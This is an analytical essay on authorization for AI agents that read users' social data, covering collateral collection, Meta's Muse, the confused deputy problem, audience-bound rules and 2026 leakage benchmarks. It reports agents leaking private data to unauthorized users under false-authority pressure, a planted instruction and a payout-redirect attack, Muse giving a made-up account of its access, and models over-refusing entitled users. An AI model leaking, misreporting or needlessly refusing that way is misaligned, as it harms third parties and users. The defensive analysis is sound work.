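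The main drawback of an automatic threshold is that it shuts out close friends who keep in touch elsewhere. One of Gilbert and Karahalios's participants rated a friendship 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model predicted 0.47 because the two mostly used email, phone and instant messages. Mondal and colleagues' results suggest this is common. Their participants definitely wanted to keep sharing a post in 34.7% of cases where the friend had not visibly interacted with them in the past year, and definitely wanted to stop in only 8.3%. A rule that hid posts from inactive friends would therefore make about four clear mistakes for each clear success.

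Thresholds help with stale links because the time since the last communication was the model's strongest predictor. They are weaker against bots. The model gave 0.44 to someone the participant barely knew and had rated 0, because their mutual friends had fairly strong ties to the participant. The 2011 bots also collected mutual friends, and an AI-run account could hold conversations to raise its score further.

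Limits on new links are aimed at bots, but they are easy to set too high. The 2011 bots sent up to 25 requests a day to avoid triggering tests for automated behaviour, but averaged 84 each over the eight weeks, so a limit of two a day would have allowed just as many. A limit that low would annoy a student who had just started university and met fifty people in a week. The platform could instead make new friends wait a month before their agents can read anything, but a bot could wait that long too. Neither measure affects the acquaintances and former friends already on Ben's list.

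Rate limits directly address exhaustive reading. If Ana's 500 friends each post five times a week, her agent needs to read 2,500 posts to write a complete weekly summary. A limit of 2,500 posts a week would allow that, but reading all 920,000 of her friends' posts would take about seven years. But the agent could still spend one week's allowance on all 1,840 of Ben's posts. A separate limit on each owner's posts would protect him better. At 20 posts a week, the agent would need 92 weeks to read everything he has written.

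Such a limit might keep Ana's agent from finding a restaurant that Ben recommended three years ago. The platform would also have to count past reads, which Fong's rule doesn't use, and someone with a hundred fake accounts would get a hundred allowances. The old classmate's agent could still read 20 of Ben's posts every week, even if Ben didn't want it to.

Ben could also set a stricter policy for agents than for people. All his friends could still open his posts themselves, but when a request came through an agent, the platform would check that a ∨ ⟨close friend⟩ a holds for the user the agent was working for, not for other people who had installed it. This policy wouldn't stop a bot that posed as a human reader and that Ben had accepted as a friend. But Ben would need to label only a few people, and if he forgot a close friend, she could still open the post herself.

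## Friends who never agreed to the agent

Chloe accepted Ana as a friend and set her photo to be visible to "friends". Neither decision was about the company that runs Ana's agent, which Chloe may never have heard of. But if Ana lets the agent read everything Ana can see, that company can end up with a copy of the photo on its servers.

When the platform treats the agent as Ana, it gets from Chloe's decisions to this result in three steps:

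1. Chloe's policy, a ∨ ⟨friend⟩ a, admits Ana.
2. The agent presents Ana's token, so the platform sets v to Ana.
3. The policy is true for Ana, so the platform sends the photo to whoever made the request, which is the agent's provider.

Chloe agreed to the first step and Ana to the second. Nobody asked Chloe about the third.

Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues call this collateral information collection in *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications*. The term describes someone obtaining a person's data through an action that the person didn't start. It is a case of interdependent privacy, in which one person's privacy depends on other people's decisions. In economic terms, Ana's choice has an externality, a side effect that falls on Chloe.

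Chloe showed the photo to Ana, and Ana chose to show it to the provider. This amounts to indirect consent from Chloe only if consent is transitive, so that agreeing to Ana means agreeing to whomever Ana agrees to. Symeonidis and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Chloe doesn't know whether Ana has installed an app that collects her data, so any indirect consent is uninformed. And Facebook's defaults favoured sharing with friends' apps, so a user who left them alone hadn't necessarily chosen to share. The case for indirect consent is somewhat stronger under a "friends of friends" policy, because Chloe would then have knowingly let Ana's choices widen her audience, though only to Ana's friends and not to Ana's software.

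### Facebook's friend permissions

Facebook's early app platform assumed transitive consent. *Privacy Protection for Social Networking Platforms*, by Felt and Evans, describes how the platform worked shortly after its launch in May 2007. When Jane installed an app, its developer could request information about Jane, her friends and the other members of her networks, such as her college. The developer could therefore see data about people who had never befriended him. Those people couldn't see his data in return and might not know who he was.

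In October 2007, Felt and Evans installed each of the 150 most popular apps on an almost empty account. If an app asked for more data or stopped working, they tried it again on an account with a full profile. They then recorded whose data each app appeared to use. "Public" here means information that people use to find or identify someone, such as a name.

| Apps that used | The user's own data | Friends' data | Strangers' data |
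|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 133 | 99 | 51 |
| Private data | 12 | 10 | 7 |

In a survey of 150 Facebook apps, only 10 visibly needed friends' private data, but the platform made it available to all 150, including 13 that used no personal information. Of the 14 apps that used anyone's private data, four broke Facebook's terms by copying it into profiles inside the app, where users without access to the original could see it. The survey could detect only what an app displayed, so it would have missed any developer who stored friends' data without displaying it.

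Felt and Evans proposed a fix called privacy-by-proxy. An app that wanted to show Ben's birthday would send the platform a page with a placeholder in it. The platform would fill in the date only if the person viewing the page was allowed to see it, and the developer would never receive it. Each app would also get its own encrypted version of Ben's user number, so two apps couldn't match their records. This would have suited 141 of the 150 apps, because they did nothing with personal data except display it. Ana's agent could remind her of Ben's birthday this way, but it couldn't choose his present, because it would have to read the posts behind the placeholders.

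From April 2010, Facebook offered developers permissions for particular kinds of friends' data, such as `friends_birthday` and `friends_location`. The person installing the app approved these permissions, and neither Facebook nor the app notified the friends.

The best-known use of this mechanism is the Cambridge Analytica case. Aleksandr Kogan's app "thisisyourdigitallife" collected Facebook profiles in collaboration with Cambridge Analytica, a political data company. According to news reports that Symeonidis and colleagues cite, 270,000 people installed the app and it obtained about 87 million profiles, so about 99.7% of the people affected had not installed it. The company could use the profiles to target political advertising, but it is much less clear whether this changed the result of the 2016 US presidential election. Both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica denied wrongdoing and said they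 had followed the rules.

Facebook had withdrawn the permissions before the case became a major scandal in 2018. In April 2014, it introduced a new version of its developer interface that replaced them with a single permission, `user_friends`. The new version required both friends to consent, and developers had to submit their apps for review. Apps could keep using the old version for another year. Kogan's app could have collected at most 270,000 profiles if mutual consent had applied to it from the start.

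However, the new interface didn't fully enforce the new rule. Symeonidis and colleagues tested it and could still retrieve up to 14 profile attributes of any friend through versions of it that stayed in service until July 2017. They reported this to Facebook and had received no answer by April 2018. Ben couldn't have discovered the problem, because he had no way to see what his friends' apps received.

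### What users wanted instead

Symeonidis and colleagues also asked 114 people about friends' apps collecting their data. 81% were very or extremely concerned that it happened without their approval, and 77% that nobody notified them. They worried most about photos, followed by videos and current location. Birthdays were among their smallest worries.

The participants came mainly from the researchers' own friends and acquaintances. They were well educated, and many knew a lot about computers, so the percentages don't represent Facebook users in general. Their answers still show which controls they were missing. If a friend's app were about to collect their data, 99 of the 114 said they would restrict what such apps could get. Only 23 would ask the friend to remove the app, and 8 would end the friendship. A notice without a setting to restrict access would therefore leave most of them unable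 to respond as they preferred.

Two thirds of the participants were also at least very concerned about not being told when their own apps could collect their friends' information. Asked what they would do, 64 said they would restrict the app's access to that information and 61 said they would remove the app, with some choosing both. Only 25 said they would ask their friends for approval. These are stated intentions, and it is easier to say in a survey that you would remove an app than to give up one you like. But they suggest that Ana might protect Ben if the screen where she connects her agent let her exclude her friends' data.

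Collateral collection becomes likely when a user has many friends, even if none of them is careless. Using figures from 2012 to 2014, Symeonidis and colleagues estimated that someone with 200 friends had about an 80% chance of having at least one who used TripAdvisor, the most popular app in their data that collected friends' information.

A developer with several apps could also combine the data they collected, because every app received the same Facebook user number for a given person. Two companies in the same data offered 163 and 130 apps. Suppose Ben is friends with Ana, whose horoscope app collects her friends' birthdays, and Dev, whose travel app collects his friends' locations. If one company owns both apps, it learns Ben's birthday and location although he installed neither. A single AI agent with access to posts, photos and messages can collect this range of information.

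### Muse and the people its users know

Meta released Muse, its personal AI agent, in September 2026. When Muse reads a user's Instagram account, Meta runs both the agent and the platform. Users can also connect Muse to their email and to services run by other companies, where it is an outside reader much like Ana's agent.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions, which users can open through Muse's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people who come up in the user's chats, messages and emails, including people who don't use Muse. The pages record how the user and a contact met, their shared interests and past arguments, and "tensions and alliances" in the wider group. Muse had 4 million users, according to TIME.

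A page like this contains much of what a friendship edge leaves out, including whether two people still get along. It can also help the person it describes. In its launch post, Meta (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. If Chloe has a nut allergy, she might be glad that Ana's agent has a record of it, but she might not want the agent to keep a page on her quarrel with her sister.

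A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute TIME's findings and said Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share". This is the argument from transitive consent again, since the "you" who chooses is Ana. Meta says she can also look at the files, export them and tell Muse to forget things. Chloe can't do any of this, and she may not know the page exists.

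Meta says it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents, and that each Muse runs on a separate virtual computer that other agents can't reach. Muse does pass on general lessons, such as when reminders work best, after removing names and other identifying details. If these protections work as described, they keep Chloe's page from spreading, but she still has no say in whether Muse writes it.

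On November 23, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into Muse, Meta's AI agent. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), Knudsen's office demanded documents about any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". The office is also looking into reports that Muse showed some users other people's details, including bank balances. Meta had 30 days to respond, and the investigation has not yet established that the company broke the law.

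In a separate dispute, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without his permission. Meta denied it. Heer (2026) sets out both positions in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*. Muse can read the messages only when a Mac setting called Full Disk Access and a "Messages Connector" in Muse itself are both on. Aten says he explicitly declined the connector and later found it switched on.

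Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of this by adding code to his own Mac app that tried to open the message database. The Mac blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried to open the database through another program that might have that access, and the Mac showed a confirmation prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed. These tests are good evidence that Muse can't read messages on a Mac where nobody has granted Full Disk Access, but they don't explain how the connector came to be on. According to Reece, Muse's own explanation, about reading notifications, was made up.

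Aten and Meta disagree about whether Aten gave permission, but in both versions the people who wrote to him gave none. When Apple announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access in October, it warned that such access can "compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with" (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). But its remedy is to require a very explicit action by the Mac's user, so it protects Chloe only if Ana reads the warning and decides not to grant access.

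Chloe's settings on a social platform don't help her here either. Muse can learn about her from Ana's email or when Ana mentions her in a chat, and neither involves requesting anything Chloe has posted. Meta could let people refuse to have a page and apply that refusal to everything Muse reads, but someone without a Meta account would then have to give Meta a name and an email address to refuse.

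### Photos and threads with several owners

So far, each item has had one owner whose wishes the platform could look up. But suppose Chloe's photo also shows Ben. In Fong's model, Chloe owns the photo and Ben has no say, although a photo of his face may matter more to him than to her.

A simple multi-party rule gives everyone with a stake in an item their own policy, and grants access only if all of the policies are true. With Chloe and Ben as the two stakeholders, the platform tests

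P_Chloe(Chloe, v, G) ∧ P_Ben(Ben, v, G).

Both of them use the "friends" setting, which admits the person who set it and that person's friends. The results are odd:

| Requester | Chloe's policy | Ben's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | granted |
| Ben | no | yes | refused |
| Chloe | yes | no | refused |
| Dev | no | yes | refused |

Ben and Chloe aren't friends, so each one's policy blocks the other. Neither can open the photo, though Chloe uploaded it and Ben is in it, but Ana can. The platform can fix this by always giving stakeholders access, but then Ben can open a photo that Chloe limited to "friends", even though she doesn't know him. Perhaps that's fair, since he is in it.

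Ben would grant Dev's request, but Chloe wouldn't. Requiring everyone's approval settles the disagreement in favour of the stricter person. A majority vote ends in a tie, and if the platform lets the uploader break ties, the uploader alone decides who sees a photo with two stakeholders. With more people, a majority can outvote the person with the most to lose, such as a party guest photographed asleep on the floor.

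Deleting the photo is harder still, because neither keeping nor deleting it is obviously the cautious choice. The platform has to decide in advance whose preference wins when people disagree. If Ben wants the photo gone and Chloe wants to keep it, requiring both to agree to delete it favors Chloe, while requiring both to agree to keep it favors Ben.

If an agent needs approval from everyone in a photo, it will be unable to read many group photos. Suppose each person allows friends' agents with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. An agent could then read 64% of photos with two people in them (0.8²), but only about 11% of those with ten (0.8¹⁰). The platform would also have to know who is in each photo. It could rely on users to tag one another, which misses many people, or run face recognition on everyone. Most of the people the approval rule is meant to protect would probably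 dislike face recognition even more than the agent.

Message threads look easier to filter because each message has a clear author, but an agent that sees only the messages from people who allow it can misunderstand the conversation. Suppose Ben, Chloe and Ana are arranging dinner, and only Chloe objects to agents. Ben suggests Friday, Ana says that's perfect, Chloe asks for Saturday instead, and the other two reply "fine". Without Chloe's message, Ana's agent would book a table for Friday. Withholding messages also fails to keep Chloe's information private if someone quotes her, or if Ana writes, "Sorry to hear about the surgery, Chloe."

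For a thread, the platform could instead mark where a message is missing, so that the agent can ask Ana about it. She has read the message and can answer "Saturday" without passing on anything else Chloe wrote.

### Who should have to agree

The simplest remedy is a friend-install policy, which lets Ben decide what his friends' agents may read, but he has to find the setting and use it. Facebook once had a similar setting. Among Symeonidis and colleagues' participants, 51% had changed their privacy settings, and 35% of those had limited what friends' apps could collect. That is about 18% of all participants, far fewer than the 81% who were very or extremely concerned about collection without their approval. Some of those who hadn't limited collection may not have known the setting existed.

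Facebook's rule for friend lists requires both friends to have granted the app permission. The rule protects people without their having to find a setting, and it lets an app collect data only about people who use it. It would have been very effective against Kogan's app. For agents, though, it has two problems.

People who use an agent haven't necessarily agreed to let other people's copies of it read their posts. Someone might install the agent to sort their own holiday photos and find that this has opened their posts to every friend who uses it. The platform would need to ask users separately whether they want to use the agent and whether other people's copies may read their posts.

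The rule also favours large providers. If 2% of Ana's 190 friends use her agent, it can read posts by about four of them, compared with 76 if 40% do. The most popular agent would be much more useful than its rivals simply because it was popular, and people would feel some pressure to install it to avoid being left out of their friends' plans. It would also hold data on both sides of more friendships than any rival.

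Default refusal means that no agent may read Ben's data for a friend until Ben allows it. This protects people who never use the setting for friends' agents. Facebook had a similar setting for apps, and about 82% of the survey's participants had not used it. Default refusal also makes agents much less useful at first. Ana's agent could ask Ben for permission to read his posts, but a message saying "Ana would like help choosing your birthday present" would spoil the surprise. And if each of Ben's 190 friends had an agent that asked him something once a week, he would get about 27 requests a day.

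Default refusal could also push users towards agents that work in a logged-in browser, where the platform may not be able to apply Ben's policy.

A default that varies with the kind of data would reduce these drawbacks. The platform could let friends' agents read birthdays but refuse photos, videos and locations until the owner allows them, which roughly matches what worried the survey participants. But it shouldn't follow the survey mechanically. Sexual orientation was also among the attributes that worried participants least, and the average is a poor guide here because disclosure can be dangerous for the minority who do worry.

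Of these remedies, refusing access by default, with a personal policy that can override the default, seems best for anything more sensitive than a birthday. If the default is too strict, Ana loses some convenience, but Ben can still change the setting. With a default that is too permissive, Ben may never find out that his data was shared, and changing the setting later doesn't remove copies already made.

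### Showing a friend's post to someone else

People have always been free to show a friend's post to others. Ana can show Chloe's photo to Dev on her phone, read Ben's post aloud at dinner, or take a screenshot. No platform prevents this, and few people would want one to try. If Ana may show her sister a few of Ben's posts and ask what to buy him, it seems arbitrary to stop her from asking an agent the same way.

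Letting an agent read a single post is comparable to showing it to another person, but the comparison is weaker when the agent reads everything. When Ana shows her sister one of Ben's posts, she has chosen it and thought, at least briefly, about whether he would mind. If she did this twice a day, she would show people 730 posts a year. If her 190 friends each post five times a week, an agent that follows them all would read 49,400 posts a year, and Ana wouldn't consider any of them individually.

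Ana's sister will also forget most of what she saw, while an agent can store the text and search it years later. Muse's instructions show that a widely used agent already keeps organized notes on its user's contacts. If her sister gossips, Ben may hear about it and be more careful about what he tells Ana. He is unlikely to hear about a page of notes on a company's server, so he has no reason to be more careful.

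This reply doesn't cover every use of an agent. Suppose Ben posts that his father has died, and Ana pastes the post into an assistant and asks how to comfort him. She chose the post herself, Ben would probably accept her reason for sharing it, and she could just as well have asked her sister. The difference is that the assistant's provider may keep the text.

A platform could build this distinction into its rules. It could let Ana hand posts to her agent one at a time, with a button that only she can press, and apply Ben's policy on agents whenever the agent fetches posts by itself. Ana could then get help with Ben's present by choosing five or six posts that show what he likes. This would take her a few minutes, and she would probably leave out the post about his health.

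## When one agent acts for many users

Ana and Dev use the same third-party agent, and such an agent may switch between users within seconds. In *RBAC Isn't Enough for AI Agents*, the developer nate (2026) reports watching an internal agent access eight people's files for four requesters in under a minute.

Fong's rule depends on a path from the owner to the requester. If the platform treats the agent as the requester, the path from Chloe runs through Ana to the agent no matter who is asking. That path shows only that at least one of the agent's users could open Chloe's photo, which isn't a reason to show it to Dev when he asks.

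### Three possible rules

Let S be the set of people who use the agent, p the principal of the current request, and A the audience for the answer. The owner is u, as before. A platform could check the owner's policy in three ways:

- Union: P(u, v, G) is true for at least one v in S.
- Bound: P(u, p, G) is true.
- Intersection: P(u, v, G) is true for every v in A.

The user's grant to the agent and the owner's policy on agents still apply on top of these. With Ana and Dev as the agent's users, the rules give these results:

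| Who asks, and where | Item | Union | Bound | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev, alone | Ben's post | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev, alone | Chloe's photo | yes | no | no |
| Dev, in a group chat with Ana | Ben's post | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev, in a group chat with Ana | Chloe's photo | yes | no | no |
| Ana, in a group chat with Dev | Ben's post | yes | yes | yes |
| Ana, in a group chat with Dev | Chloe's photo | yes | yes | no |

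The union rule gives Dev a photo he could not open himself. The bound rule prevents this, but in the group chat its result depends on who asks. If Ana asks, the agent may fetch the photo and describe it in front of Dev. Only the intersection rule protects Chloe in every row.

When the principal will see the answer, the intersection rule never allows anything that the bound rule refuses. Otherwise, the platform should check both rules. For example, if Ana tells the agent to send Dev a summary without copying her, and the platform checks only the intersection rule, she could have the agent use posts that Dev may read but she may not.

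The intersection rule also allows everything if the software lists nobody in the audience, because a condition on every member of an empty set counts as true. This could happen when an agent runs overnight with no one in the conversation. Liu (2026) proposes a safer default in *Authorization Before Context*. If the software can't establish who is present, it treats the audience as everybody, so only public items pass.

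Developers can adopt the union rule for private posts by accident, though few would choose it. As nate points out, if a system checks the agent's own identity, the agent gets the combined access of everyone it serves. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, addresses the same danger for actions that affect several principals. It requires the authority of all of them by default, and developers must state explicitly when one person's authority is enough, as it might be for a form that either parent can sign.

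### A program with two masters

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes how a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, used its own authority for a user who lacked it. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

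Hardy traced the problem to the compiler, which "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) breaks the confused deputy into four conditions, which fit the shared agent well:

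1. Dev may not open Chloe's photo.
2. The agent may open it, because it holds Ana's token.
3. Dev sends the agent a request.
4. The agent opens the photo as a consequence of Dev's request.

The platform can't see the last two. It receives a valid token for Ana and correctly finds that Ana may open the photo. An ordinary token doesn't identify the request that led to its use.

Dev might ask for pictures from a trip to the lake, with no intent to trick the agent, and the agent might use Ana's token to find the best ones. Surapani and colleagues also point out that an agent's choices are probabilistic, unlike those of ordinary software. An agent could pick the right token in every test and the wrong one a week later.

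Tymshare first let the compiler "switch hats" to specify which authority it was using. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to that file without looking anything up by name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

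### Binding a request to its principal

An agent's provider has a similar choice. It can keep every user's token in one store and let the model write the name of the user whose token it wants, which leaves the choice of hat to the model. It can also give each task one person's token and no other. The second design is closer to a capability, and it makes the bound rule much easier to enforce:

1. Dev sends a question from his logged-in account. The provider's software identifies him from the login, not from anything in the message.
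2. The software creates a task record that names Dev as the initiator.
3. It attaches Dev's token to the task. The token names both Dev and the agent.
4. The platform reads Dev's identity from the token, tests Chloe's policy for him and refuses the photo.
5. Whatever the platform does return goes into a context that belongs only to this task.

If Ana's token isn't available to the task, neither a mistake by the model nor an instruction planted in a comment can make the agent use it. The software should also check the initiator before each call. Auth0 leaves that check to the application, and skipping it would let the agent work for Dev on a task that Ana had started.

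A token should also work only at the service it was issued for. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to check this and forbids them to pass a client's token to another service. Developers call the intended service the token's "audience", a term unrelated to the people who read the answer.

Common tools for building agents don't do this binding for the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let developers control which tools a model can see, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a model's call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account because the call had the right format. Similarly, if a photo tool accepts a user's name as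 an input, "Ana" would pass a format check whether or not that value is authorized.

Identifying an agent correctly doesn't protect data if part of the system ignores that identity. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared store whose gateway identified the calling agent but returned records requested by ID even if they belonged to groups the agent wasn't allowed to read. After a fix in May 2026, a new test found no such leaks in 36 attempts.

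Binding becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the agent that Dev is talking to asks a separate photo-search agent for help. If the second agent has its own broad access and doesn't know that the request came from Dev, the confused deputy problem returns. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that language models tend to accept such requests as legitimate because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires the authority at every step to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human. Here, the photo-search agent would have to receive proof of Dev's grant and search only what he may see.

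With a third-party agent, the platform can't confirm that the provider does any of this. It receives Ana's token and has to rely on the provider's word that Ana is the one asking. It could require a fresh signature from Ana's phone for each task, but then the agent couldn't start a task while her phone was off.

### The agent as a hub

Adding a shared agent to the graph can also shorten the paths between people. If the agent is a single node with an edge to each of its users, any two users are at most two steps apart.

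Suppose Chloe also installs the agent and shares her photo with friends of friends. Dev is three friendships away from her, but only two steps away through the agent. A platform that counted steps regardless of edge type would show the photo to Dev and to every stranger who used the agent.

Chloe would be affected even if she didn't install the agent. Ana's installation alone would put Chloe within three steps of every user of the agent and within four steps of anyone who had a friend among them. If the agent were popular, that could be almost everyone on the platform.

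The other measures of closeness fail in a similar way. If the platform gave each install edge a trust level of 0.9, the path from Chloe through the agent to Dev would score 0.81. The path from Chloe through Ana to Ben scored 0.54 in the earlier example, although it consists of real friendships. If agents had ordinary accounts that people could befriend, two strangers who befriended the same two popular agents would have two friends in common.

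Fong's "friends of friends" formula avoids most of this because ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a follows only friendship edges. It wouldn't help with agents that users had befriended, since those edges would be friendships too. A platform should therefore mark every agent-run account and exclude its edges from friendship paths. An install edge can come first or last in a path, but never in the middle. Cheng and colleagues' two rules for apps fit this pattern, since friend·install ends at the app and install·friend starts from it.

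The platform could also create a separate node for each user's copy of the agent. Chloe's path would then go through Ana to "Ana's agent", which has no edge to Dev. This removes the hub, and the path again identifies the person the agent is working for. The provider still has to use the right copy for each request, and a single assistant in a group chat doesn't clearly belong to any one user.

### Keeping a surprise party from Dev

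Ben is planning a surprise party for Dev. He writes a post about it and shares it with all his friends except Dev. A day later, Dev asks the agent what Ben is doing on Saturday.

The union rule lets the agent read the post because Ana is Ben's friend and, unlike Dev, isn't excluded. The agent can then tell Dev about his party without anyone having decided to tell him, and Dev doesn't need a second account to get around the exclusion.

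The union rule weakens exclusions more than it weakens ordinary policies. The agent can read a friends-only post if at least one of its users is the owner's friend, but it can read a post open to "everyone except Dev" as long as it has one user who isn't Dev. Checking the agent's own identity instead would also let it read the post that excludes Dev, because the agent isn't Dev.

The bound rule keeps the secret when Dev asks alone, but it fails if Ana forgets that Dev is in the group chat and asks the agent there what she should bring on Saturday. The intersection rule would exclude the post. The agent should then answer the group as if the post didn't exist, because refusing to discuss Ben's plans would also give Dev a hint. It can send Ana the details in a private message.

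The stakes are much higher when someone excludes an abusive former partner who happens to use the same agent as their friends.

### Answering a whole group

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the source of the earlier example about a chief financial officer's agent, traces the problem to OAuth, which assumes that software acts for one person. Agents have no standard way to stay within the permissions that every member of a channel has.

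Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, calls the remedy audience-aware authorization. Before the agent retrieves anything, the system checks who is in the channel, computes what every one of them may see, and gives the agent a credential that covers only that. The salaries never reach the agent, so it can't repeat them.

Kolhe works on AI agents at Okta, which sells this kind of software, and supports the case with four serious security flaws found in 2025. These are weak evidence because checking the members of a channel would have stopped none of them. In three, an attacker made the product send data to an outside address, and in the fourth, an attacker could pose as another user. The financial officer's agent is a better example because it leaks salaries without any attacker.

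The check is harder when the chat and the data are on different services. If Ana's group chat is on Slack and Ben's post is on her social platform, only Slack has the list of chat members. The provider would have to match each member to an account on the social platform. A member without an account there has no node in the graph, so the whole group would be denied friends-only posts. The provider can also infer from the check that Ben's policy doesn't admit Dev if the platform returns Ben's post for Ana alone but not for Ana and Dev together.

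### How the overlap shrinks

Adding someone to the audience can only reduce what the agent may use, because everyone in the audience must be allowed to see an item before the agent can use it. When Ana is the only person in the audience, the agent can use both Ben's post and Chloe's photo. If Dev joins her, the agent can use only the post, because Dev isn't allowed to see the photo. If Chloe joins too, the agent can use neither, because she isn't allowed to see the post.

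The overlap can shrink quickly. Suppose Ana has 190 friends who share their posts with friends, and each person who joins the chat is friends with 30% of those remaining. The agent can use posts from 57 of them after one person joins, 17 after two and 5 after three. The decline would be slower in a group of old classmates, who have many friends in common. In a chat with a landlord, the agent could probably use little besides public posts.

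A private reply avoids most of this loss. The agent can give the group an answer based on the overlap and send Ana a fuller one under the bound rule. But it should write the group's answer first, or in a separate context, so that nothing it retrieves for Ana alone can influence that answer.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) proposes adjusting the answer rather than withholding the source. In its example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets the detailed figures, while a junior analyst gets a general overview. This would keep the agent more useful than a plain refusal would, but it doesn't solve the group case, where everyone reads the same answer. It also depends on a separate reasoning component to judge what is appropriate, and the paper doesn't test one. Even a less detailed answer about Chloe's photo, such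 as "Chloe isn't well", might reveal more than she wanted Dev to know.

### When someone joins later

Suppose Ana and Chloe are chatting, and the agent describes Chloe's photo, which both are allowed to see. An hour later, Ana adds Dev to the chat.

The agent can use the new audience for the next question. Its context is a bigger problem, because the conversation that the model reads before it answers still contains the description of the photo. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) rechecks stored items before every model call against the people present at that moment. A provider would have to apply the same check to recent messages, or the model could repeat the description without retrieving anything.

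Dev might also scroll up and read the old answer. The chat service could hide all earlier messages from new members, or it could hide only the agent's answers that drew on items they aren't allowed to see. The second option would require the provider to record which items the agent used for each answer.

Dev could also join while the model is still writing. Liu fixes the audience for each call when the call begins, so a later change affects only the next call. A provider should therefore check membership again just before posting the answer.

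Unlike a friendship policy, Liu's rule admits an item only if everyone now present was also present when the agent learned it, unless someone explicitly widens the audience. If a new member were one of Chloe's friends, her setting would let them see the photo, but Liu's rule would by default still withhold what the agent learned before they joined. Applying both rules would be very safe but would make the agent seem forgetful.

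### How well models keep users apart

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models can enforce these boundaries themselves. In the access-control test of Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, a model guarded a restricted resource, such as a salary database, while several simulated users wrote to it. Some had permission and some didn't. In some versions, users also claimed false authority, applied pressure or played a role. The privacy score measures how well the model kept restricted information from users without permission, and the utility score measures how well it served those who had it. These are results for five of the 26 models:

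| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two GPT models protected the data partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, although it too leaked sometimes. An average score can also obscure how often a model leaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 78 for privacy at the end of the conversations, but it had leaked to at least one unauthorized user in 36% of them. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

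Yang and colleagues also reran the conversations of four models with the other speakers removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less, but the other three leaked more, and GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1. The researchers think the presence of legitimate users had helped those three models keep to the policy. Developers therefore can't assume that extra users will make a model either less or more careful.

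*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested the audience problem using 562 generated group conversations among teams of 20 coworkers. In each, an assistant spoke for one employee and had notes from that person's earlier private conversations, which included sensitive facts such as a health condition. A colleague then asked the assistant a work question, and a careless answer could reveal those facts.

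In one comparison, the prompt stated who should not receive the sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro still revealed it in 23.5% of group conversations, compared with 9.9% when it answered one colleague privately. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 26.7% and 14.2%. The other five models tested were small enough for an organization to run on its own computers, and they leaked the information in 57% to 70% of group conversations.

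Without such a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked in 39% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 49%. A strict privacy instruction reduced both rates to about 9%, but it also reduced the share of useful answers, from 82% to 66% for GPT-5.5. In follow-up tests, the stronger models often seemed to understand who should know what, even though they had revealed the information, so confusion about who was present was not the only cause of the leaks.

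The conversations were artificial, and the researchers counted any disclosure as a leak because the employee had stated no preferences. Some real employees wouldn't mind a colleague knowing about a doctor's appointment. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a leak rate of 9% would be far too high for an agent that answers thousands of questions a day.

### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

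*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves access decisions out of the model and into software that works out each user's permissions, gives each user a separate context and checks every answer before sending it. On Yang and colleagues' access-control test, it achieved a perfect privacy score with all four models tried. With a DeepSeek model, utility rose from 0.60 to 0.99, probably because the model no longer had to handle everyone's requests in one conversation.

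The perfect score doesn't rule out leaks, because the final check searches each answer for the same protected words and values that the test counts as leaks. A paraphrased secret would pass both. This matters a lot for social data, because nobody can list in advance every phrase that would reveal what is in Chloe's photo. Separate contexts alone weren't enough in this design, since the DeepSeek model's answers leaked in 6.8% of cases before the final check.

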